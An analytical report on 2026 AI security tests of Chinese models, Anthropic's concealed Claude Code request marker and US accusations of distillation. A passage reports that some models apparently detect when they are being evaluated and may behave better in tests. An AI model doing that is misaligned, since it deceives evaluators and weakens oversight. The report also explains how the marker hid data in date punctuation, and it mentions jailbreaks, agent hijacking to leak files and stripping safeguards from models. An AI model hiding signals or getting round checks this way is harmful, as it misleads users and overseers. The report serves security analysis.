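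Separating the two effects requires testing the same model with and without a filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, came close by comparing Moonshot's hosted version with the published weights on another company's servers. But the hosted version had both a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the other had neither, so any difference between them cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

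Hartford's broader accusation was that the DeepSeek report did not clearly distinguish the company's app from its downloaded weights. He suggested running the model at home and watching the network traffic, which would show nothing leaving the machine. That test addresses the fear that the model secretly reports to Beijing, but not the hijacking results. If an agent can send email or open web pages, an attacker can trick it into leaking the user's files, even when the model runs on the user's own computer and the developer neither intended the leak nor learned of it.

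### Unpublished test questions

Hartford also called private benchmarks "advocacy research", because outsiders cannot reproduce them. Evaluators keep questions secret because the answers to a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well without having the skill. But readers then have to trust that the evaluator chose fair questions and marked the answers correctly.

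V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on two tests that had not been fully published, but by only 5 points and 1 point on two well-known public tests. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on the public tests, but a simpler explanation is that the unpublished tests were harder and separated strong models from weaker ones more clearly. GPT-5.4 mini shows a similar pattern, with scores within three points of V4 Pro's on both public tests and on PortBench, one of the two unpublished tests.

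V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32% against 46%, so the gap did not depend on secret questions alone. However, CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from part of the set. CAISI also said it had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which would have prevented it from picking those on which DeepSeek did badly. Outsiders could check this more easily if CAISI published the list before each evaluation. CAISI could also let an evaluator in a third country run the secret questions.

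Some problems may go undetected whatever questions a test includes. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so CAISI's security results could be too favourable to such models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This possibility is not evidence of a hidden danger in any particular model, and testing a model serves little purpose if a good result can never count in its favour.

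### Whether the testers got the best out of Chinese models

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. They choose the instructions, the tools and the amount of text the model may produce, and a model can fail because of these choices. If the testers know American models better, they may set up the test in a way that suits those models.

UK AISI wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do at best, since it had made no special effort to improve their results. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, an independent study using ten simulated break-ins, supports the general point. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 tended to find different weaknesses, and their combined results matched those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. However, the two models together used twice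 the token budget, so this shows what a resourceful user could achieve with both, not that either model was as good as Opus.

CAISI used the settings the developers recommended and reproduced the scores they had published on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. These checks make a faulty installation unlikely. They are weaker evidence that the models performed as well as they could as agents, because answering a science question does not involve using tools or planning over many hours.

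Equal limits can also be unequal in practice. UK AISI estimated that one network attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with $85 could therefore run the DeepSeek model about 71 times:

$85 / $1.19 ≈ 71.

More attempts would help a model that sometimes succeeds but would do little for one that always gets stuck at the same step, and V4 Pro fell well short of completing the attack. The criticism of CAISI's elicitation is therefore a good reason to treat the gaps it measured as upper estimates, but only a very large improvement would close the gap between 32% and 76% on ExploitBench.

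### Independent results and the Chinese response

Other testers have confirmed parts of CAISI's findings. Researchers had already reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025 (Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). The best confirmation of the cyber results is a separate UK AISI study, which used 70 of its own hacking tasks. Like CAISI, it found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the longer network attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI also found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured in 2025.

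Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 more favourably than CAISI did, finding it on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Their findings may be consistent with CAISI's, because finding a flaw is a different task from building a working attack on it. Z.ai's own figures for its next model, GLM-5.3, show the same split. In August the company reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

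The Decoder suggested that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. The White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of the skill. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into training its model for hacking. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 dedicated training on hacking tasks, which suggests that a Chinese developer can improve this skill without copying it from another model.

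China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation accusation and argued that companies in both countries commonly use the technique, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Its statement, a response to an American threat of investigations and sanctions, did not dispute any test scores. Chinese authorities had also begun building their own safety benchmark, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Chinese testers will be able to examine Chinese open-weight models as closely as CAISI does, but they cannot download the leading American models.

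## China's alert on Claude Code

Chinese testers cannot download Anthropic's models, but anyone can reverse-engineer Claude Code, the program that connects a programmer's computer to them. On 30 June 2026, developers who had reverse-engineered it reported that it secretly marked some requests from users with apparent links to China. An Anthropic engineer confirmed this the same day and promised to remove the code. On 8 July the NVDB warned Chinese users of a "security backdoor" in the affected versions. Anthropic had deliberately hidden the feature, but it revealed much less than the NVDB's wording suggested.

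### The marker in the date line

According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 first exposed the feature. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026), the developer Thereallo printed the relevant code from version 2.1.196, then the latest release. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026), another developer, Schmalbach, compared several versions and found the same mechanism.

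Claude Code normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic's server, but a setting lets users send them to another address. Some companies use it to route their programmers' requests through an internal gateway. Others use it to reach relay services, which pass requests on to AI companies and often resell access to their models.

If the user had left this setting empty or entered Anthropic's own address, the program added no marker. For any other address, it made three checks:

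1. Was the computer's clock set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone, the two zones for mainland China?
2. Did the server's name match a hidden list of 147 domains? The first entry, "cn", covered every address ending in .cn. Other entries belonged to Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, or to services that appeared to relay access to Claude.
3. Did the server's name contain one of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu", most of which refer to Chinese AI developers?

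The program then hid the answers in the system prompt, the background text that it sends to the model along with the user's request. One line of that text gives the date, and the program changed its punctuation:

| Punctuation | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Date separator | Hyphen (2026-06-30) | The clock is not on a Chinese time zone |
| Date separator | Slash (2026/06/30) | The clock is on Shanghai or Urumqi time |
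| Apostrophe in "Today's" | ' (U+0027) | The server's name matches neither list |
| Apostrophe in "Today's" | ’ (U+2019) | It matches the domain list only |
| Apostrophe in "Today's" | ʼ (U+02BC) | It contains a keyword only |
| Apostrophe in "Today's" | ʹ (U+02B9) | It matches both lists |

The codes in brackets are the numbers by which computers tell the four characters apart. To a person they look almost identical.

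Schmalbach reproduced the mechanism with the server address deepseek.cn and a clock set to Shanghai time, which produced the line "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30." The slashes mean that the clock was set to a Chinese time zone. The apostrophe, U+02B9, means that the server's name matched both lists, because it ends in .cn and contains "deepseek".

Two date formats and four apostrophes make eight possible lines, enough to hold the answers to three yes-or-no questions:

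2 × 4 = 8 = 2³.

The server's full address could not be worked out from the line. A server called zhipu.cn, for example, would have produced the same line as deepseek.cn. Schmalbach also found that this part of the program did not look up the user's internet address or check whether a virtual private network was running.

The marker went to whichever server the user had chosen. A relay service would pass the marker to Anthropic only if it forwarded the full prompt. If a user had connected Claude Code directly to DeepSeek's server, DeepSeek would have received the marker, and Anthropic would have learned nothing unless DeepSeek passed it on. Schmalbach did not record live traffic, so nobody has shown publicly how many marked requests reached Anthropic.

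Anthropic may have hidden the marker in the prompt because a relay service can remove technical labels from a request but normally has to forward the prompt for the model to answer it. The time zone would also give Anthropic a clue to the user's location, which a relay otherwise conceals by sending requests from its own internet address.

### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X on 30 June. He called the feature "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had "been meaning to take this down for a while", and would remove it completely in the next day's release.

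The two lists support the purposes he gave, since they cover relay services and most of the Chinese developers that Anthropic had accused of training models on Claude's outputs. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), an article from the Chinese developer community CSDN, reports that Anthropic had also said in February that it was investing in defences against distillation. Leaked source code for Claude Code contained another such defence, a switch that added fake data to requests so that anyone who trained a model on them would get worse results.

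But the lists covered more than was needed to counter resale and distillation. They also included companies better known for online shopping, video or social media than for AI models, and every address ending in .cn. Together with the time zone check, this would have helped Anthropic find ordinary users in China. Shihipar did not mention that purpose, although Anthropic openly bars such users.

The claim that the team already planned to remove the marker is harder to assess. Schmalbach found no marker in version 2.1.90, but it was present in 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April. Shihipar may have dated the experiment from when the team began work on it. The marker was still in version 2.1.196, and the copy Thereallo examined was signed on 29 June, the day before the discovery became public. The team could evidently remove the marker quickly, so if they had wanted to for some time,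 they had not treated its removal as urgent. One user asked Shihipar whether the code would have stayed if nobody had found it.

Anthropic has also left technical questions open. Outsiders know what the program sent but not what Anthropic did with it. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted a week later that the company had not published a detailed account of the incident. Penligent, another security vendor, listed what such an account should contain, including how Anthropic's servers processed the marker, how long the company kept the results and which release removed the last of the code.

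### Concealment and consent

Developers mostly criticized the secrecy. Anthropic did not mention the check in the release notes for version 2.1.91, and it scrambled the two lists so that a simple text search would not reveal them. Thereallo thought looking for resellers made sense and called this "not a malicious feature", but still objected to it. A coding agent depends on its users' trust, and Thereallo argued that hiding the marker made "every other privacy claim harder to believe".

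LegitMichel777 called the practice "a fundamental violation of user trust" and warned that Anthropic could use the program's access to take control of a machine or steal data. The program has that power because of the permissions users give it, not because of the marker. The published code did not read anyone's files or run additional commands. The marker is a reason to trust Anthropic's restraint less, but it is not evidence that the company abused its access in other ways.

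Some users replied that many programs collect similar information, such as time zones and network settings, for their makers. Schmalbach disagreed, because companies normally send such data in a labelled field that users can find and read about in a policy. Anthropic disguised the information as punctuation in an ordinary sentence. Schmalbach still thought "spyware" went too far and preferred "covert route fingerprinting".

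A serious argument for some secrecy is that resellers can avoid detection if a company publishes its exact method. Schmalbach answered that Anthropic could have disclosed the type of check without the details, for example by telling users that prompts may contain information about how requests were routed. Users could then have decided whether to accept the check. Several critics also thought that skilled operators could easily defeat the marker, in which case hiding it gained Anthropic little.

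Thereallo's complaint that the feature mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things" was too broad. A German company that ran an internal gateway under an unlisted name got the same date line as any other customer. A smaller group risked being flagged by mistake, such as researchers outside China who used a listed relay service, or people who connected Claude Code to a Chinese model they were entitled to use.

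The discovery embarrassed Anthropic because the company had presented itself as an opponent of surveillance. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) notes that it had refused to let the US government use Claude to monitor Americans and had gone to court over the resulting dispute.

### What the NVDB wrote

Yicai printed the NVDB's short notice of 8 July in full in *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026). The NVDB wrote that it had recently detected a serious security backdoor danger in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. It said a "built-in" monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, such as users' region and identity identifiers, to remote servers without their consent.

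The Chinese text is clearer than CNBC's English phrase "security back-door vulnerability". The NVDB used *yinhuan* (hidden danger), not *loudong* (vulnerability). That word and the reference to a built-in mechanism correctly imply that Anthropic added the feature deliberately.

The NVDB advised users to check their systems for the affected versions and immediately uninstall them or upgrade to the latest secure version, from which Anthropic had removed the "backdoor code". It also advised organisations to restrict which outside servers their development tools could contact from important parts of their networks, and to monitor the traffic.

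The notice did not credit the developers who had published the code eight days earlier. CNMO's *工信部发布风险提示* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the notice, traced the affair to the Reddit post. The NVDB may have confirmed the finding itself, but the range of versions it listed, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, matches the range in which outside developers had already found the marker.

### How the claims compare with the code

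The NVDB's claim about consent has the best support. Anthropic had not announced the check, had taken steps to hide it, and did not dispute the developers' description of how it worked. Its reply to the notice did not address consent, but said that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That is a fair description of its rules, but a company can still mislead people about what its program does even if it forbids them to use it. The marker could also affect users outside China.

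The claim about location is true only in a loose sense. The program reported whether the computer's clock was set to one of two time zones, which together cover mainland China. It did not report a city, an address or coordinates. It would also have marked a laptop as Chinese if a programmer from Beijing had taken it to Paris and left it on Beijing time.

The claim about identity is even weaker. The marker contained no name, account number or device number. At most, it suggested that a user had some connection to an unspecified Chinese company or AI developer. However, Anthropic could have linked a marked request to the account that sent it, and would have had to do so to act against resellers.

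The identity claim may have another basis. The code that Thereallo published shows that Claude Code could also include the user's email address, unconcealed, in the same block of background text as the hidden marker. The NVDB did not list the identifiers it meant, but if they included the email address, its claim was more accurate than the marker alone would justify.

The statement that data went to "remote servers" is also vague. Every hosted AI model sends data to a remote server, and in this case the user had selected the server. Shihipar's explanation makes sense only if Anthropic expected to receive some of the markers, so the NVDB was probably right that the information left the country in some cases.

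The most important fact the NVDB left out was that the program added a marker only when a user had redirected its requests. The NVDB's wording suggested that everyone with an affected version was sending out sensitive data. Many Chinese users did rely on relay services, since Anthropic did not serve them directly, so the warning was more relevant in China than elsewhere. But organisations needed the detail about redirection to find out whether their own machines had sent anything, and the developers had already published it.

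Whether the marker was a backdoor depends on the definition. It qualifies in the broad sense because it could send information out of the system, though only the answers to three yes-or-no questions. To many engineers, a backdoor is a secret way into a system, and the marker gave nobody access to the user's computer. Penligent found neither "backdoor" nor "hidden tracker" entirely satisfactory. "Undisclosed data flow" is more accurate and would have given Chinese companies a better idea of what had gone wrong.

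### An upgrade instead of a ban

Anthropic had removed the tracking code before the NVDB issued its warning. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal on 1 July, and PC Gamer's *China's National Vulnerability Database warns that recent Claude Code models have a* reported that version 2.1.200 was available by 3 July, five days before the warning.

The notice could still be useful despite the delay. Companies often keep using old versions of a program, especially when they test updates before installing them. Security agencies also have a good reason to wait for a fix, because they can then tell users what to install. But users who had already updated no longer had the problem the notice described.

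The NVDB, a Chinese government platform, named particular versions and said that an upgrade would be enough, which was a much narrower remedy than a ban. The order against Micron had named no fault that the company could fix, whereas Anthropic could satisfy the NVDB's objection by removing some code, and had apparently done so already. The NVDB was in effect telling users that they could install a newer version, even though Anthropic, an American company, did not allow them to use the tool.

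The advice to monitor traffic was less useful against this marker. The marker was part of a request that the user had told the program to send, so monitoring would normally have shown an expected connection to an expected server. Finding the marker required reading the request itself, character by character. Malwarebytes recommended capturing full requests in a test environment and searching them for unusual characters.

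Restricting a coding agent's outside connections is still sensible, because the source code it sends to a hosted model is far more sensitive than a time zone. The upgrade did not remove this exposure, and the NVDB did not say how much of it a company should accept.

### The grey market for Claude

Anthropic bars users in China, and foreign companies that Chinese companies own, on what it says are national security grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code nevertheless became popular with Chinese programmers. Belanger, citing The Washington Post, reported that resellers charged as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100 a month.

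Chinese authorities also objected to this market. On 8 June, a month before the NVDB's notice, the Ministry of State Security warned about services that relay requests to foreign AI models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry acknowledged that the services were convenient and cheap, and that some operators were legitimate. But it said others lacked proper qualifications and stored users' data without adequate encryption, so the data could leak or be sold. It also warned of unauthorised data transfers abroad and advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

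The ministry had identified a larger risk than the marker, which was that a relay operator can usually read everything that passes through its service, including a company's unpublished code and any passwords in it. Anthropic's marker added three yes-or-no answers to a request the relay could already read in full. A Chinese company that followed the NVDB's advice by upgrading Claude Code but kept using the same relay would have removed the marker while leaving its code and passwords exposed to the relay operator.

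Anthropic worried about relay services because they can hide who is using its models and why. On 10 June it wrote to the US Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had detected. The operators allegedly used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the letter named Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, which makes the company's AI models.

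Anthropic's figures suggest why it might have wanted a signal such as the marker. Spread evenly over the 45 days, they come to about 26 exchanges per account per day:

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26.

A busy programmer could easily make that many requests, so an individual account might have looked normal. A common marker would have helped Anthropic see that many accounts belonged together. The marker was active throughout the period, but Anthropic has not explained how it used the results. It may have found the accounts in other ways.

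Outsiders cannot check the figures without Anthropic's records, and Belanger reported in early July that Alibaba had not commented. Separate evidence makes distillation by Chinese companies plausible. In February, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested. One of Alibaba's Qwen models resembled Claude and sometimes identified itself as Claude. But the study came before the alleged campaign, so it cannot confirm it, and a model may also pick up another model's name from text on the internet.

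### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Alibaba acted before the NVDB did. On 2 July it told employees they could not use Claude Code in the office from 10 July. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, saw the internal notice. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that Alibaba put the tool on a list of "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities" after what the company called a comprehensive evaluation. *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Alibaba also told staff to remove Claude models from company computers.

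Alibaba had good reason to worry, because Anthropic's hidden list included its domain alibaba-inc.com and one belonging to its financial affiliate, Ant Group. CNMO, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Ant had given employees business accounts for Claude through a company in Singapore. Anthropic's rules also bar foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a marker pointing to Ant could have drawn attention to those accounts.

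In a related explanation cited by Belanger, an anonymous source told Reuters that individual users risk little if Anthropic catches them breaking its rules, but that a company of Alibaba's size could face legal and compliance problems. Alibaba also had to consider how continued use would look after Anthropic had accused it before the Senate. These security and legal reasons for a ban remain even if Claude Code contains no hidden marker.

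Alibaba also had a commercial interest in the ban. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, Alibaba told employees to use its own coding platform, Qoder, instead. The ban took effect a week after version 2.1.200 appeared, so it did not depend on the marker being present. TechNews' *阿里巴巴一刀切斷 Claude Code，中國 AI 走向主權控制新階段* (2026), a commentary from Taiwan, argued that the decision looked like security management but was closer to a declaration of industrial policy. That reading fits the move to Qoder, but it leaves out Alibaba's legal exposure, which would have been a strong reason to stop using Claude Code even if Alibaba had no product of its own.

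### Who expected to benefit

Analysts expected the NVDB's warning to speed up the move to Chinese coding tools. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) named ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder as likely beneficiaries. Cai Peng, a cyber security lawyer in Beijing, expected more Chinese companies to give up foreign AI tools because of security concerns and China's "strategic imperative" of technological self-reliance. These forecasts date from the week of the notice and do not show that programmers had switched.

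The notice could give domestic companies only limited help. Anthropic had already stopped offering Claude officially in China, so Trae and Qoder faced no authorised competition from it. They still had to win over programmers who went to considerable trouble to use Claude. Jiang reported in June that Chinese developers kept seeking out American models because these were better at coding. A warning might persuade a company's security department to forbid Claude Code, but a programmer working alone could follow the NVDB's advice by upgrading and keep using it.

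The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, argued openly for domestic technology in an editorial on 10 July. The editorial, *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), called the affair the "Trojan horse" of the AI era and concluded that real security required "independent and controllable capabilities" across the hardware and software supply chains. It also promoted Chinese open-weight models to other countries, especially in the Global South, as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

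The newspaper fairly questioned why Anthropic had not told users about the check if it only wanted to prevent abuse. But the editorial also compared Claude Code to a repairman who secretly goes through a customer's documents, although the published code did not search users' files. It based its charge of double standards on the claim that Western politicians had never produced solid evidence of data leaks from Chinese AI. South Korea's findings about DeepSeek's app contradict that claim. Anthropic and DeepSeek had both failed to tell users about a data flow, and DeepSeek's contained far more information, including the text of prompts.

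### A routine notice or an industrial measure

Given the call for self-reliance, the NVDB's notice could also be read as industrial policy. The ministry that runs the NVDB also promotes China's technology industries, and the notice came six months after the reported instruction to replace American and Israeli security software. The strong wording also helped Chinese competitors. The NVDB used the word "backdoor", which is more frightening than "undisclosed marker", and did not mention that the marker was limited to redirected requests.

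The notice's content suggests an ordinary security advisory more than an attempt to promote domestic tools. The NVDB described a feature that existed, gave the correct range of versions and accepted an upgrade as a remedy. It did not recommend Trae, Qoder or any other replacement. Its earlier warnings about OpenClaw had also been inconvenient for large Chinese companies. An agency that only wanted to push users towards domestic tools could have advised them to uninstall Claude Code without offering the option to upgrade.

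The timing fits both explanations. The NVDB published its warning after days of public anger at Anthropic, when it would attract the most attention. But it also published soon after a fixed version became available, as an agency trying to give practical advice might do. Alibaba's decision came too early to be a response to the warning, which suggests that large companies had their own reasons to drop Claude Code.

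The NVDB most likely issued a fairly routine notice in exaggerated language, which state media then used to support an existing industrial policy. This would not have required a coordinated plan, because the foreign product had a real and embarrassing fault that security officials could warn about and state media could use to argue for domestic technology.

Anyone with version 2.1.196 could check the central fact, so the NVDB's motive matters little there. It matters more to whether the agency judges foreign and domestic products by the same standard. ByteDance and Alibaba may also want to detect people who resell access to their coding tools, Trae and Qoder. If a developer found a similar hidden marker in either tool, the NVDB's response would be better evidence of its priorities than the notice on Claude Code.

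## American measures against Chinese AI developers in 2026

Anthropic said it had hidden a marker in Claude Code partly to catch companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. On 8 September 2026, ten weeks after developers exposed the marker, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a warning about the same practice. The agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. They were warning American AI companies about some of their own customers, whereas most security advisories warn users about a product that may harm them. Over the same year, politicians in Washington also pressed American businesses to stop using Chinese open-weight models.

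### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and stores the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to give the same answers. In its simplest form, the training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ ln *p*(each token in the teacher's answer).

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to a token the teacher wrote. A probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one of 90% adds only 0.1. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because they teach the student a method as well as a result.

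AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A company with access to a competitor's model can distil that too, without breaking into a computer or stealing the weights. But the big American developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

### What the agencies alleged

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The six companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, services that combine many AI models, and relay services that Chinese users call "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of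 developers.

Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. MiniMax allegedly planted instructions to make Claude Code identify as a MiniMax product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

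The agencies listed the models and skills that each company had supposedly copied, but their accounts of the individual companies do not include the records outsiders would need to check these lists. Some details also look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those 12 include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they gave would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and reuse, so copying it would not have required fake accounts or a relay service.

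These errors make it harder to accept the unpublished evidence on trust, but they do not refute the main accusation, which fits the separate signs of distillation that Chinese researchers found in February.

The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The volume of data neither proves nor disproves this. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the agencies cite, says the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 10 billion copied tokens would be a tiny share of that:

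10 billion / 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.07%.

But developers first train a model on huge amounts of ordinary text and then refine it on far fewer, carefully chosen examples. A small amount of copied reasoning could matter a great deal in that second stage. Testing the claim properly would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

Citing the same technical report, the agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of obtaining data by distillation. DeepSeek had stated in the report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Journalists and investors often ignored that limit, so the correction was useful, but the agencies did not offer a better estimate.

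The agencies wrote only that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not necessarily mean that Beijing ordered it. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

### Whom the advisory protects

The agencies asked American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information about them with competitors and cloud providers. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce.

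These measures do not protect ordinary users from a dangerous product. When someone distils Claude, its other customers lose no data and keep control of their computers. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security organisation, told utilities that the recommended measures were meant for AI developers and lay outside the utilities' usual concerns.

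The agencies stressed the harm to "U.S. technological leadership". They said distillation let Chinese companies build frontier models faster and more cheaply. This can be a security concern as well as a commercial one, because Washington restricts exports of AI chips to slow China's progress, and distillation reduces the computing power a Chinese developer needs. But protecting a country's lead over its rival is also industrial policy.

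The advice to alter answers could itself harm customers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggested giving suspected copiers shallower reasoning, or different but still correct reasoning, without telling them. Legitimate safety researchers should be told of such changes, but a company cannot always recognise them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5,000 of a company's million business accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch 4,500 distillers and flag 9,950 innocent customers:

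9,950 / (9,950 + 4,500) ≈ 69%.

More than two thirds of the accounts receiving worse answers would then belong to innocent customers, who would have no way of knowing their answers were worse. A company could reduce this problem by having staff review each case or by blocking suspicious accounts openly, but real distillers who were openly blocked would know to move to a new account.

### Whether copied models are more dangerous

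The best argument that distillation threatens the public is that it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer collecting training data can keep the useful answers and discard the refusals. The separate filters that screen requests stay on the American company's servers, so the new model lacks them. If the developer publishes the new model's weights, anyone can use it without supervision.

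In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, made a version of this argument in a memorandum on distillation. But according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the guardrails he mentioned were those that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Losing them might make a chatbot more biased, which is a different danger from helping someone attack a hospital.

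In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote that users could remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer they did not name had reported that the model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also pointed to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

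These are good reasons to worry about capable open-weight models, but they do not show that distillation made the models dangerous. Users can remove the safeguards from American open-weight models too. Distillation may pass on hacking skills less well than other skills, as The Decoder suggested about Kimi K3. A developer can also add its own training in hacking, as Z.ai did, so stopping distillation might delay dangerous models without preventing them.

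### Common practice and unsettled law

The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to how the six companies had used it. In a letter of 24 July, published as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, twenty-five technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, had already asked policymakers to respect that distinction. They favoured "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" over sweeping restrictions on the technique. In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and publicly described how it had used distillation in training, according to Caixin Global (2026).

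It is unclear whether distillation is legally theft. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Violating a company's terms of use may be a breach of contract, but that does not automatically make the copying a crime or give the company ownership of every answer its model produces. Using fake accounts and false payment details is easier to condemn because it is deceptive, whatever the law says about distillation.

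CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over training on copyrighted material. This practice differs from distillation because an author whose book ends up in a training set usually had no contract with the AI company. But a company that defends training on books without permission is in a weak position to argue that training on its chatbot's answers is obviously theft.

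Much of the public evidence also comes from companies that compete with the accused. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. In June Anthropic took its accusations against Alibaba to the Senate. Investigators would have to start with these companies whatever their motives, because they have the account records. The agencies may also have had independent intelligence, but outsiders cannot tell how much of what the agencies say repeats what the companies told them.

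### The Chinese replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry repeated its earlier argument that American companies also use distillation, and added that some had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also offered to discuss AI with Washington on equal terms.

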